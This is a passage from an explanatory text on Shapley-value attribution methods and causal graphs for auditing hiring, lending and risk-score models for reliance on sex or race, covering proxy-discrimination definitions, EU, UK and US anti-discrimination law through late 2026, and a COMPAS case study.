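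A larger region $Z$ brings the scores closer to marginal values but makes them more sensitive to odd model behaviour in unlikely cases. An auditor who uses the method should report how the region was chosen, because a firm could otherwise pick one that leaves out the people its model treats badly.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, take a different approach. They fill in absent features from a reference input, then multiply the model's output by the probability density of the resulting combination, so that rare combinations count for little. The drawback is that the scores explain this product instead of the model. Taufiq and colleagues give a striking example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ completely:

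$$e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The only feature the model uses gets zero credit, and all the credit goes to the feature it doesn't use. Without the multiplication, filling in absent features from the same reference input would give all the credit to $x_1$.

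## Attributions that use a causal graph

Neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values account for why features are related. Women in the moving company's data might lift less because sex affects strength, or because something else affects both sex and strength. An applicant's sex helps determine her score only in the first case.

If a model never receives sex as an input, changing the sex field doesn't change any score, but sex may still affect the score indirectly by affecting how much an applicant lifts. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the reverse, where an input affects the prediction but not the real outcome. Raising the ice cream sales fed to a model can raise the number of drownings it predicts, even though selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that the inputs that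 change a prediction are exactly the direct causes of the outcome, but only under strict conditions, such as having no unobserved variables. Even then, an input that has no effect on the prediction could be an indirect cause.

Several methods credit indirect influence by using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

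$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression to defend marginal values, but they meant setting some of the software's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues use it to mean setting the features in the world, which also changes anything those features cause.

If the arrows explain all the dependence between features, the absent features have the distribution

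$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{j\in\bar S}P\bigl(X_j\mid X_{pa(j)\cap\bar S},\,x_{pa(j)\cap S}\bigr)$$

where $pa(j)$ is the set of direct causes of feature $j$. Each absent feature responds to its causes but not to its effects. If sex affects strength, setting sex to "woman" lowers expected lifting ability, but setting lifting ability to a low value changes nobody's sex.

Causal Shapley values satisfy all four axioms about the game, but not the Dummy axiom about the model, under which any feature the model ignores gets zero credit. Such a feature can receive credit if it affects a feature the model uses. The method also requires a causal graph, which the model and data alone don't supply.

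Heskes and colleagues split each feature's credit into two parts. The direct part is the change in expected output when the feature's value enters the model and the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when setting the feature to that value shifts the distribution of the absent features. The direct part is always zero for a feature the model ignores, so an auditor can see that all of that feature's credit came through other features. Conditional Shapley values can be split the same way without a graph, but their indirect part measures the feature's statistical association with the absent features, which may differ from its causal effect on them.

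### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige keep the conditional value function but change how much each joining order counts:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. The main asymmetric version uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets full credit for the information it carries about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds to its known causes.

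Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry axiom and keep the other three. Frye, Rowat and Feige argue that symmetry is too restrictive when one feature completely determines another, because a user may want to give all the credit to the cause. Using fewer feature orders can also save computing time. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that exact asymmetric values are sometimes fast to compute when ordinary Shapley values are not.

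Frye, Rowat and Feige tested asymmetric Shapley values on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of the model's accuracy. That result doesn't show how much the network relies on the sex column, because sex also gets credit for predicting the features that are added later.

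Giving up symmetry can also hide a feature the model uses. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes". The features are independent, and each is "yes" half the time. When the output is 1, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If the auditor adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the data and the causal Shapley values stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second. If the first feature is sex, then sex gets an asymmetric value of zero even though the model depends on it.

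### One model under three graphs

Take the model $f=X$, which ignores a prohibited attribute $A$. Suppose $A$ is 1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half, $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The average of $X$ among people with $A=a$ is then $\rho a$. At least three graphs could produce this relation:

- **$A$ causes $X$.** Sex affects how much an applicant can lift.
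- **A common cause produces both.** Family background affects an applicant's religion and postcode, and is not in the data.
- **$X$ causes $A$.** Years of heavy work lead to a disability.

Like the ignored features in earlier examples, $A$ adds nothing if it joins after $X$, in every version and under every graph. Since $v(\emptyset)=0$, its credit is $v(\{A\})$ times the weight on the order where $A$ joins first.

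- **Marginal.** $X$ keeps its overall distribution, so $v(\{A\})=0$.
- **Conditional.** Observing $A=a$ changes the expected value of $X$ to $\rho a$, and $A$ joins first in half the orders.
- **Causal.** Setting $A=a$ also changes the expected value of $X$ to $\rho a$, but only if $A$ causes $X$. Under the other two graphs, $v(\{A\})=0$. The orders have equal weight.
- **Asymmetric.** $v(\{A\})$ is always $\rho a$, as in the conditional version. $A$ always joins first if it causes $X$, and never does if $X$ causes $A$. With a common cause, neither has to come first, so both orders count equally.

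| Credit to ignored attribute $A$ | $A$ causes $X$ | Common cause | $X$ causes $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Conditional | $\rho a/2$ | $\rho a/2$ | $\rho a/2$ |
| Causal | $\rho a/2$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Asymmetric | $\rho a$ | $\rho a/2$ | $0$ |

Only causal values give $A$ credit exactly when it affects $X$, but they give it only half of the effect. If $A$ is sex, with women coded as −1, and $\rho=0.4$, being a woman lowers the expected score by 0.4 from the average, but the causal value is −0.2. Asymmetric values give the full −0.4, but they also give $A$ credit in the common-cause case, where changing $A$ would have no effect. Heskes and colleagues show that combining the causal value function with the restricted orders fixes both problems, giving credits of $\rho a$, 0 and 0.

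Causal values can also give different explanations for equal or similar predictions. Heskes and colleagues compared two days with similar temperatures, about 13°C, in October and December. A model predicted 6,117 bike rentals for one and 6,241 for the other. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, while causal values also credited the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Similarly, if sex affects strength, a woman who lifts exactly the average amount gets −0.2 for her sex and +0.2 for her lifting ability, while a man with the same score gets the reverse.

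### Variables a decision may legitimately use

Frye, Rowat and Feige also adapt asymmetric values to test for discrimination. They distinguish permitted from unpermitted routes by which a sensitive attribute can affect a decision. A permitted route passes through a "resolving variable", which the attribute may influence and the decision may legitimately use. The method adds resolving variables before the sensitive attribute, so the attribute gets credit only for what it contributes once they are known.

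In two simulated sets of college admissions, women applied more often than men to the more competitive department. In the fair data, this alone caused the gap between the admission rates of 62% for men and 38% for women. In the unfair data, men were also more likely to receive referrals, which helped applicants get in but were missing from the records. The rates there were 64% and 36%, so admission rates barely distinguished the two cases. With department as the resolving variable, the asymmetric Shapley value for gender was approximately zero for a model trained on the fair data and clearly above zero for one trained on the unfair data.

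Marginal values should also separate these two models. An accurate model of the fair data has no need for gender, while an accurate model of the unfair data uses it as a substitute for the missing referrals. The asymmetric test has more to offer when the model never receives the attribute. Suppose the moving company's model uses lifting ability and postcode, and the auditor accepts lifting ability as legitimate. Three orders put lifting ability before sex, and in two of them postcode also joins before sex, which leaves sex nothing to add. Its credit is therefore

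$$\phi_{\text{sex}}=\tfrac13\bigl(E[f\mid\text{lifting, sex}]-E[f\mid\text{lifting}]\bigr)$$

This can be nonzero if postcode is related to sex among people who lift equally well. The factor of one third comes only from the choice of orders, so an auditor can get the full difference by adding postcode last.

The test doesn't determine which variables are legitimate. That depends partly on how the law treats indirect effects.

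### Credit on arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) argue in *Shapley Flow* that one score per feature can't properly show both direct and indirect influence. Asymmetric Shapley values can give a cause all the credit and its effects none, while causal Shapley values split the credit between them. Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows in the graph rather than to the features.

The method compares a person with a reference person. All features start at the reference values, and each arrow then passes its source's new value to its target. When a new value reaches the model and changes the output, every arrow on the path it took gets credit for the change. The method averages over a set $\Pi$ of orders, each of which finishes the paths leading out of one feature before moving on to another:

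$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl[\nu(\text{paths up to and including }p)-\nu(\text{paths before }p)\bigr],\qquad \phi(e)=\sum_{p\text{ containing }e}\phi(p)$$

Here $\nu$ is the model's output after the listed paths have passed on their values, $p$ is a path and $e$ is an arrow.

Suppose lifting ability is $0.4A$ plus other influences, and the model's score equals lifting ability. A woman scores −0.9 and the reference man scores 0.6, a difference of −1.5. Shapley Flow divides it as follows:

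| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sex to lifting ability | −0.8 |
| Other influences to lifting ability | −0.7 |
| Lifting ability to score | −1.5 |
| Sex to score | 0 |

The last row shows that the model does not use sex, and the first row shows how sex still affects the score. An auditor would otherwise need two attribution methods to learn both.

Wang and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies versions of efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom for arrows, plus a new axiom called boundary consistency. A boundary is any line across the graph with the original causes on one side and the output on the other. Efficiency requires the arrows that cross a boundary to account for the whole difference, and boundary consistency requires an arrow's credit to be the same for every boundary it crosses. Symmetry is no longer a separate axiom, though averaging over orders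 has a similar effect.

Shapley Flow does not produce a single set of feature scores that adds up to the difference being explained. Adding the credits on the arrows leaving each feature gives −0.8 for sex and −1.5 for lifting ability. With the −0.7 for other influences, the sum is −3.0, twice that difference, because influence that passes through lifting ability is counted both there and at its causes.

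Wang and colleagues applied Shapley Flow to a model that predicts survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people. For one person, race received little credit under marginal values but a lot under asymmetric values. Shapley Flow traced the difference to arrows in the causal graph that run from race through blood pressure, serum magnesium and blood protein. The researchers drew this graph themselves and call it an oversimplification, so the finding about race is only as reliable as those arrows. It is also unclear what it would mean to set a person's race while keeping everything that precedes it fixed.

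### Explaining outcomes instead of models

An auditor may have a firm's records but be unable to run its model. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, propose do-Shapley values for situations like this. They replace the model's output with an outcome $Y$, such as whether a customer stays or an applicant gets hired:

$$v(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

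If $Y$ is the output of a model that can be run, do-Shapley values equal causal Shapley values. One of the axioms requires that a variable get zero credit if setting it never changes the outcome, whichever other variables are also set.

Jung and colleagues prove that records and a graph are enough to compute these values if, roughly, no variable shares an unmeasured cause with something it directly affects. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also assumes that every combination of values can occur. The ten-applicant population fails this condition because it has no women who lift well.

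### Credit from a common effect

Conditioning on one feature can also create a relation between two others that were independent. For example, Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who take a glucose test after breakfast. 15% of the patients have diabetes, and breakfast size is unrelated to diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise.

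Under this formula, a patient with a reading of 130 has an 18% chance of having diabetes. If the patient ate only 30 units of carbohydrate, the chance rises to 97%, because such a small breakfast doesn't explain the high reading. If the patient ate 100 units, the chance falls below 0.1%. The conditional calculation attributes half of each change to breakfast, which is +0.40 for the small breakfast and −0.09 for the large one. A reader could wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

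This is called collider bias, because the arrows from breakfast and diabetes meet at the glucose reading. Collider bias can also give credit to an ignored feature that is independent of everything the model uses. Suppose half of the moving company's applicants are women and half of each sex lift well. The model scores good lifters 1 and everyone else 0. The auditor's file also records whether applicants worked for a rival that hired everyone except women who lift badly. Two thirds of the rival's former employees lift well, including all of the women. For one of those women, sex adds 1/3 to the expected score when it is added after the employment record and before lifting ability. That happens in one order out of six, so sex gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/18. Its marginal, causal and asymmetric Shapley values are all zero.

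The test with resolving variables can go wrong in the same way. If the auditor treats the employment record as a resolving variable, the record always joins before sex, and the woman's credit for sex doubles to 1/9, even though the model still uses only lifting ability, which is unrelated to sex.

To remove collider bias, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they want to score and set the others:

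$$\phi_i^{cc}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(E[Y\mid x_i,\,do(x_S)]-E[Y\mid do(x_S)]\Bigr)$$

Setting the glucose reading breaks its connection to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. The glucose reading still gets credit because it is evidence of diabetes. By contrast, do-Shapley values give both features zero because neither causes diabetes.

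The drawback is that the credits may not add up to the difference between a patient's chance of diabetes and the average. For the patient with a reading of 130 and a 30-unit breakfast, that difference is 0.82, but the credits add up to only 0.42.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley to explain the outcome, not a particular model. A model that predicts diabetes accurately from breakfast size and glucose has to use breakfast size to interpret the glucose reading. When they computed causal Shapley values for such a model, large breakfasts got negative credit, which they call false. Although that credit is wrong about diabetes, it correctly describes how the model uses breakfast size. An auditor who mistook an explanation of the outcome for an explanation of the model could miss direct use of a prohibited attribute. Suppose sex is independent of ability but affects scores on a biased test, and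 a firm's model uses sex to correct for the bias. When cc-Shapley is used to explain ability, it gives sex zero credit even though the model uses it.

### When the graph is uncertain

The main objection to all these methods is that auditors seldom know the graph. In the three-graph example, the asymmetric credit to the ignored attribute is $\rho a$, $\rho a/2$ or 0 depending on the graph, even though the model and data stay the same. A firm could choose the graph that makes its model look best. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and say that an expert should verify the information first.

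Some methods need less than a full graph. In the method of Heskes and colleagues, the user specifies a rough causal order of groups of features and whether the dependence within each group comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values from the same kind of information.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the graph from data with the PC algorithm. But the algorithm can't always determine the direction of an arrow from data. With only two features, it can't distinguish the three graphs above, because all of them can produce the same data. Other procedures can recover directions under extra assumptions, such as linear relations with non-Gaussian noise, but an auditor would then have to defend those assumptions.

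Defenders of causal methods reply that leaving out the graph doesn't avoid causal assumptions. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal values equal marginal values if all dependence between features comes from unmeasured common causes, and equal conditional values if all features influence one another. Rozenfeld shows that, with two features, conditional values are the average of the asymmetric values under two opposite graphs. In the table, the conditional value $\rho a/2$ is the average of $\rho a$ and 0. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional values treat correlation as causation and shouldn't be used when features are correlated.

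The reply is convincing when a reader takes an attribution as a claim about causes in the world, but weaker otherwise. Without a graph, marginal values still describe how the model responds to its inputs, and conditional values still describe what a feature reveals about the output. An auditor needs a graph only to claim that a person's sex or race affected the output through other features.

For that claim, the auditor can often rule out some graphs. Lifting ability doesn't cause an applicant's sex, for example. If either sex affects lifting ability or the two share a common cause, a woman's causal credit for sex in the earlier example is either −0.2 or 0, and the auditor can report both. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a similar check for larger graphs, which changes some arrows and measures how much the scores change. On census data, the scores changed when a graph with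 12 features and 26 arrows replaced a simpler causal order.

Another problem is that applicant data include only people who chose to apply. If sex and strength both affect that choice, they can be related among applicants even if neither affects the other and they have no common cause. An auditor who draws an arrow from sex to lifting ability would then mistake a pattern in who applies for an effect of sex.

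## What it means for a model to rely on a prohibited attribute

Shapley methods disagree about whether sex deserves credit partly because "relying on" an attribute has several meanings. An auditor who reports that a hiring model relies on sex could be making any of four claims:

1. Direct use: changing an applicant's recorded sex changes the output.
2. Proxy use: the model computes something that tracks sex, and the result affects the output.
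3. Association: men and women tend to get different outputs.
4. Indirect effect: sex affects other features, such as strength, which affect the output.

A model that never receives sex can't make direct use of it, but each of the other claims may still be true.

### Direct use

Write $f(a,x)$ for the output when the recorded attribute is $a$ and the other features are $x$. Direct use means that

$$f(a,x)\neq f(a',x)\quad\text{for some }a,\,a'\text{ and }x$$

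One such combination is enough, however rare. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, apply the same test to single decisions. They call a decision biased if it would change when only the protected feature is changed.

They also prove that two models can give the same output for every real person even though only one of them is biased in this sense, as with the two hiring rules that differed only on women who lift well.

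Sonna and Grastien therefore widen the definition. They look for minimal sets of facts that are enough to produce a decision, and also count the decision as biased if every such set either includes the protected feature or fits only one group. In their example, one man gets a good credit rating because of five facts, which include being single and wanting a car. No woman in the data fits that description, so they attribute his rating mainly to his gender. That conclusion seems too strong, because single women do buy cars, and if those five facts are enough, a woman with the same record would get the same rating.

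### Proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model instead. They split its program into two parts. The first, $p_1$, computes an intermediate value $U$ from the inputs, and the second, $p_2$, uses $U$ and the inputs to produce the output. The program makes proxy use of an attribute $Z$ if some split meets two conditions.

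The first condition is association. $U$ and $Z$ must predict each other well enough:

$$d(U,Z)=1-\frac{H(U\mid Z)+H(Z\mid U)}{H(U,Z)}\ \ge\ \epsilon$$

Here $H(U\mid Z)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about $U$ once we know $Z$, and $H(U,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 if $U$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

The other condition is influence. If we replace one person's $U$ with that of a second, randomly chosen person, the output must change often enough:

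$$\iota=P\bigl(p_2(X,p_1(X))\neq p_2(X,p_1(X'))\bigr)\ \ge\ \delta$$

The auditor chooses the thresholds $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with a bank that can tell applicants' race from their postcodes. Suppose there are four equally common postcodes, two white and two black. If the bank lends only in the two white postcodes, "lives in a white postcode" is a component with an association of 1 and an influence of 1/2, so this is proxy use without direct use. If the bank instead lends in one white and one black postcode, its rule is unrelated to race, so it doesn't use the information about race that postcodes still reveal.

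A bank can also disguise proxy use. Suppose it offers loans to people in white postcodes who want one and people in black postcodes who don't. If half of each group wants a loan, both groups get offers at the same rate, so comparing those rates would not reveal the proxy use. But the bank's program still determines whether each applicant lives in a white postcode, and that affects every decision.

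The definition depends on how someone wrote the program, which may seem odd. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- Direct use always counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it changes nothing.
- Adding an ignored input changes nothing.
- A model has no proxy use if its inputs are independent of the attribute.

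A small example shows the conflict. A program infers race from postcode and returns 1 if the inferred race differs from the recorded race, so it uses race directly. If we replace the recorded race with a perfect prediction from postcode, the program compares the prediction with itself and always returns 0. It still makes proxy use of race under the second requirement, but it can't under the last two, because a program that always returns 0 ignores all its inputs.

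Looking at the program avoids the contradiction, but the auditor needs access to the code. A firm could rewrite its program to hide a proxy without changing any outputs, and Datta and colleagues assume it won't try. Their algorithm can also miss many weak proxies that together have a large influence.

### Association and indirect effects

Outputs are associated with an attribute if, for some output $y$ and group $a$,

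$$P(f(X)=y\mid A=a)\neq P(f(X)=y)$$

In the earlier population of ten applicants, a company that hires everyone who lifts well hires five of the nine men and rejects the one woman. The model makes no direct use of sex, and whether it makes proxy use of sex depends on the threshold for association. The association between lifting ability and sex is only 0.08 on the scale of Datta and colleagues, because many of the men also lift badly. A large gap in hiring rates can therefore come from what their definition treats as a weak proxy.

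An indirect effect is a claim about what would have happened to the same person. Write $X_a$ for the features that person would have had with attribute $a$. There is an indirect effect if

$$P\bigl(f(X_a)\neq f(X_{a'})\bigr)>0\quad\text{for some }a,\,a'$$

while $f$ itself ignores the attribute. If sex affects strength, the rule that hires good lifters meets this condition, because some rejected women would have lifted well had they been men. If the attribute and the features only share a common cause, as religion and postcode did in the earlier example, there can be an association without an indirect effect.

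An indirect effect can also exist without any association. If race affects where people live, the disguised bank would have decided some applications differently if the applicant's race had been different, even though it approves applicants of each race at the same rate.

### Legal categories

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The corresponding categories in the European Union and Britain are direct and indirect discrimination, but Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, stress that direct discrimination is broader than disparate treatment because it requires no intent.

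| Claim | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Usually disparate treatment, if it disadvantages someone | Usually direct discrimination, if it disadvantages someone |
| Proxy use | Disparate treatment if the firm intended it, otherwise possible disparate impact | Direct discrimination if the proxy is tied closely enough to the attribute, otherwise possible indirect discrimination |
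| Association | A starting point for a disparate impact claim | A starting point for an indirect discrimination claim |
| Indirect effect | May help explain a disparity | May help show how closely a proxy is tied to the attribute |

The European distinction matters because firms can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats*, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against insurers' use of gender to set premiums, even though gender helped to predict claims.

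### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

In Europe, using a proxy counts as direct discrimination if courts consider the proxy "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Pregnancy is the standard example. In *Dekker*, the Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as sex discrimination.

British courts look for an exact correspondence, meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it was direct discrimination, even though it did not affect most men.

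The Court of Justice has been more flexible. In *WABE*, it held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require head coverings. The narrower ban could also affect people who wear large political signs, so it wouldn't count as direct discrimination under the British test. In *Jyske Finans*, however, the court refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth.

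Weerts and colleagues suggest that these cases usually depend on whether the criterion would have applied to the person if they did not have the protected characteristic. They also note that several features can form such a proxy together. For example, if a school once admitted only boys, attendance alone might not reveal a person's sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age could.

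The proxy must also have a significant influence on the decision. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their relationship ended. The employee argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman, but the tribunal found that the breakup was the reason for her dismissal.

The legal link needs to hold in only one direction, so the association measure of Datta and colleagues is a poor guide to it. Suppose half of all applicants are women, 4% of the women are pregnant and no men are. Pregnancy then reveals sex with certainty, but most women aren't pregnant, so the association is only about 0.02. An auditor who set the threshold $\epsilon$ at 0.1 would miss pregnancy, the best-known proxy in European case law.

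Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a one-way test that would catch it. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, flags a feature if any of its values or ranges contains a high enough share of one group. The threshold is

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population and $B$ is the strength of evidence that the auditor requires. With $B=19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. This makes proxies for small groups easier to find than a fixed threshold would. But the test shows only that a feature could reveal membership of a group, not that the model uses it that way.

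### United States law in late 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits credit discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics. Regulations under the Act had supported disparate impact claims since 1977, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reverses that position. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

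Under the new rule, a statistical gap in lending isn't enough to violate the Act. Neutral criteria are still illegal if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Proxy use that a training algorithm produces by accident would therefore probably be legal under the CFPB's reading. Age is still the only prohibited characteristic that a statistical credit-scoring system may use directly as a variable.

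Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and lower courts have assumed that it does or said so with little analysis. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second challenge.

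The rule also doesn't change other statutes. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders may still face them. States can go further, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The mortgage industry is asking a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

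Disparate impact claims in employment fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and date from a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Traditionally, a worker had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could then defend the practice as serving a legitimate business purpose, but the worker could still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

The Justice Department now wants a much narrower reading of Title VII. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office reads Title VII as covering only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The opinion doesn't bind courts, but it could affect which cases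 the government brings. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Some state and local laws address automated hiring. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which measures the association between group membership and selection.

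### No required attribution method

None of these US rules requires Shapley values or any other attribution method. The CFPB left the courts to decide what statistical evidence would prove discrimination. It declined to clarify whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance.

The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit models, to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules don't specify how to do this. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages, so an auditor has to check which ones apply at the time of the audit.

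### From an attribution to a legal finding

An attribution can support one of the four claims without supporting the others. Suppose an auditor adds a column for race to the bank's data and calculates Shapley values for an approved applicant. None of the three lending rules uses that column.

| Bank lends to | Proxy use of race | Marginal: race, postcode | Conditional: race |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in white postcodes | Yes | 0, 0.50 | 0.25 |
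| People in one white and one black postcode | No | 0, 0.50 | 0 |
| People in white postcodes who want a loan, and people in black postcodes who don't | Yes | 0, 0.25 | 0.08 |

The marginal values correctly show that no rule uses race directly. But they are identical for the first two rules, even though only one of those rules sorts people by race. The values show that the bank uses postcode, but not what information the bank gets from it.

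The conditional values distinguish all three rules in this example, but a nonzero value doesn't prove proxy use. Under the rule that hires good lifters, sex gets half of the woman's shortfall, even though lifting ability is only weakly associated with sex on Datta and colleagues' scale.

Proving one of the claims doesn't settle whether the model is illegal. A nonzero marginal score for age would show that a credit model uses age directly. But US lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system if they don't count old age against an applicant. Datta and colleagues leave such questions to people, who judge separately whether each proxy use is acceptable. They give the example of hairstyle, which US law doesn't treat as a proxy for race even when the two are highly correlated.

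Weerts and colleagues likewise warn against turning the law into a mathematical test. A model could fail their test for proxies without being illegal, or pass it and still discriminate directly in some other way.

Intent is even harder to establish from scores. Two lenders could use the same postcode rule, one because it predicted repayment and the other to keep out black borrowers. Their models would get identical attributions, but under the CFPB's reading only the second lender would clearly have broken the law. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence about why each lender chose the rule, such as design documents or emails.

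## Credit for race in a risk score that never received race

Courts and other criminal justice agencies in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial score for how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Race is not one of its inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, disputed this. The company keeps the score's formula secret.

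COMPAS never receives race, so the marginal Shapley value of race is zero. The conditional value can be nonzero. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) estimated it from the records, without access to the COMPAS formula, in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*.

### Cohort Shapley

Their method comes from Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*. A cohort is the set of people who match one person on certain features. The calculation for that person goes as follows:

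1. Average the predictions for everyone in the data.
2. Reveal one of the person's features, keep only the people who match on it, and average again. The feature gets credit for the change.
3. Reveal the other features one at a time in the same way.
4. Repeat this for every order of the features and average each feature's credit.

In symbols, if $C(S)$ is the cohort that matches the person on the features in $S$, and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, then

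$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)}\hat y_i$$

Exact matching gives the conditional value function computed from the records. Few people match exactly on features such as income, so the analyst has to decide how close two values must be to count as similar.

Mase and colleagues describe cohort Shapley as changing what we know about a person, whereas other methods change the person's feature values. Cohort Shapley therefore never needs a prediction for a made-up person. It can also explain anything else in the records, such as whether a defendant was arrested again.

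### The COMPAS study

The study covered 5,278 Black and White defendants. Mase and colleagues used five features: race, gender, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. COMPAS places defendants in ten risk bands, and the prediction was 1 for the top six and 0 for the bottom four.

Five features this coarse have only 120 possible combinations. Two defendants with the same combination get the same credits, even if COMPAS put one in the lowest band and the other in the highest. The credits explain the average prediction for people who share a defendant's recorded features, and that average may be far from the defendant's own score.

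| Quantity explained | Mean credit to race, Black defendants | Mean credit to race, White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | 0.067 | −0.101 |
| Arrested again within two years | 0.032 | −0.048 |
| Actual outcome minus prediction | −0.035 | 0.054 |
| False positive | 0.022 | −0.033 |

For predictions, the credit to race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White one. It was larger in magnitude for men (0.072 for Black men, −0.112 for White men) than for women (0.045 for Black women, −0.065 for White women).

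The two figures in each row express the same finding. With exact matching, race's credit always averages zero over the whole sample, so a positive average for one group forces a negative average for the other. The White figures are larger in magnitude only because the sample has fewer White defendants.

Prior arrests had a mean credit of only 0.016 among Black defendants, but positive and negative credits can cancel in an average, so a low average doesn't mean race is more important to COMPAS than prior arrests.

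About half of race's credit in the predictions also appears in the actual rearrests. The third row is the second minus the first, because Shapley values are additive. It is negative for Black defendants, which means that knowing their race lowers the expected number of rearrests relative to the number predicted.

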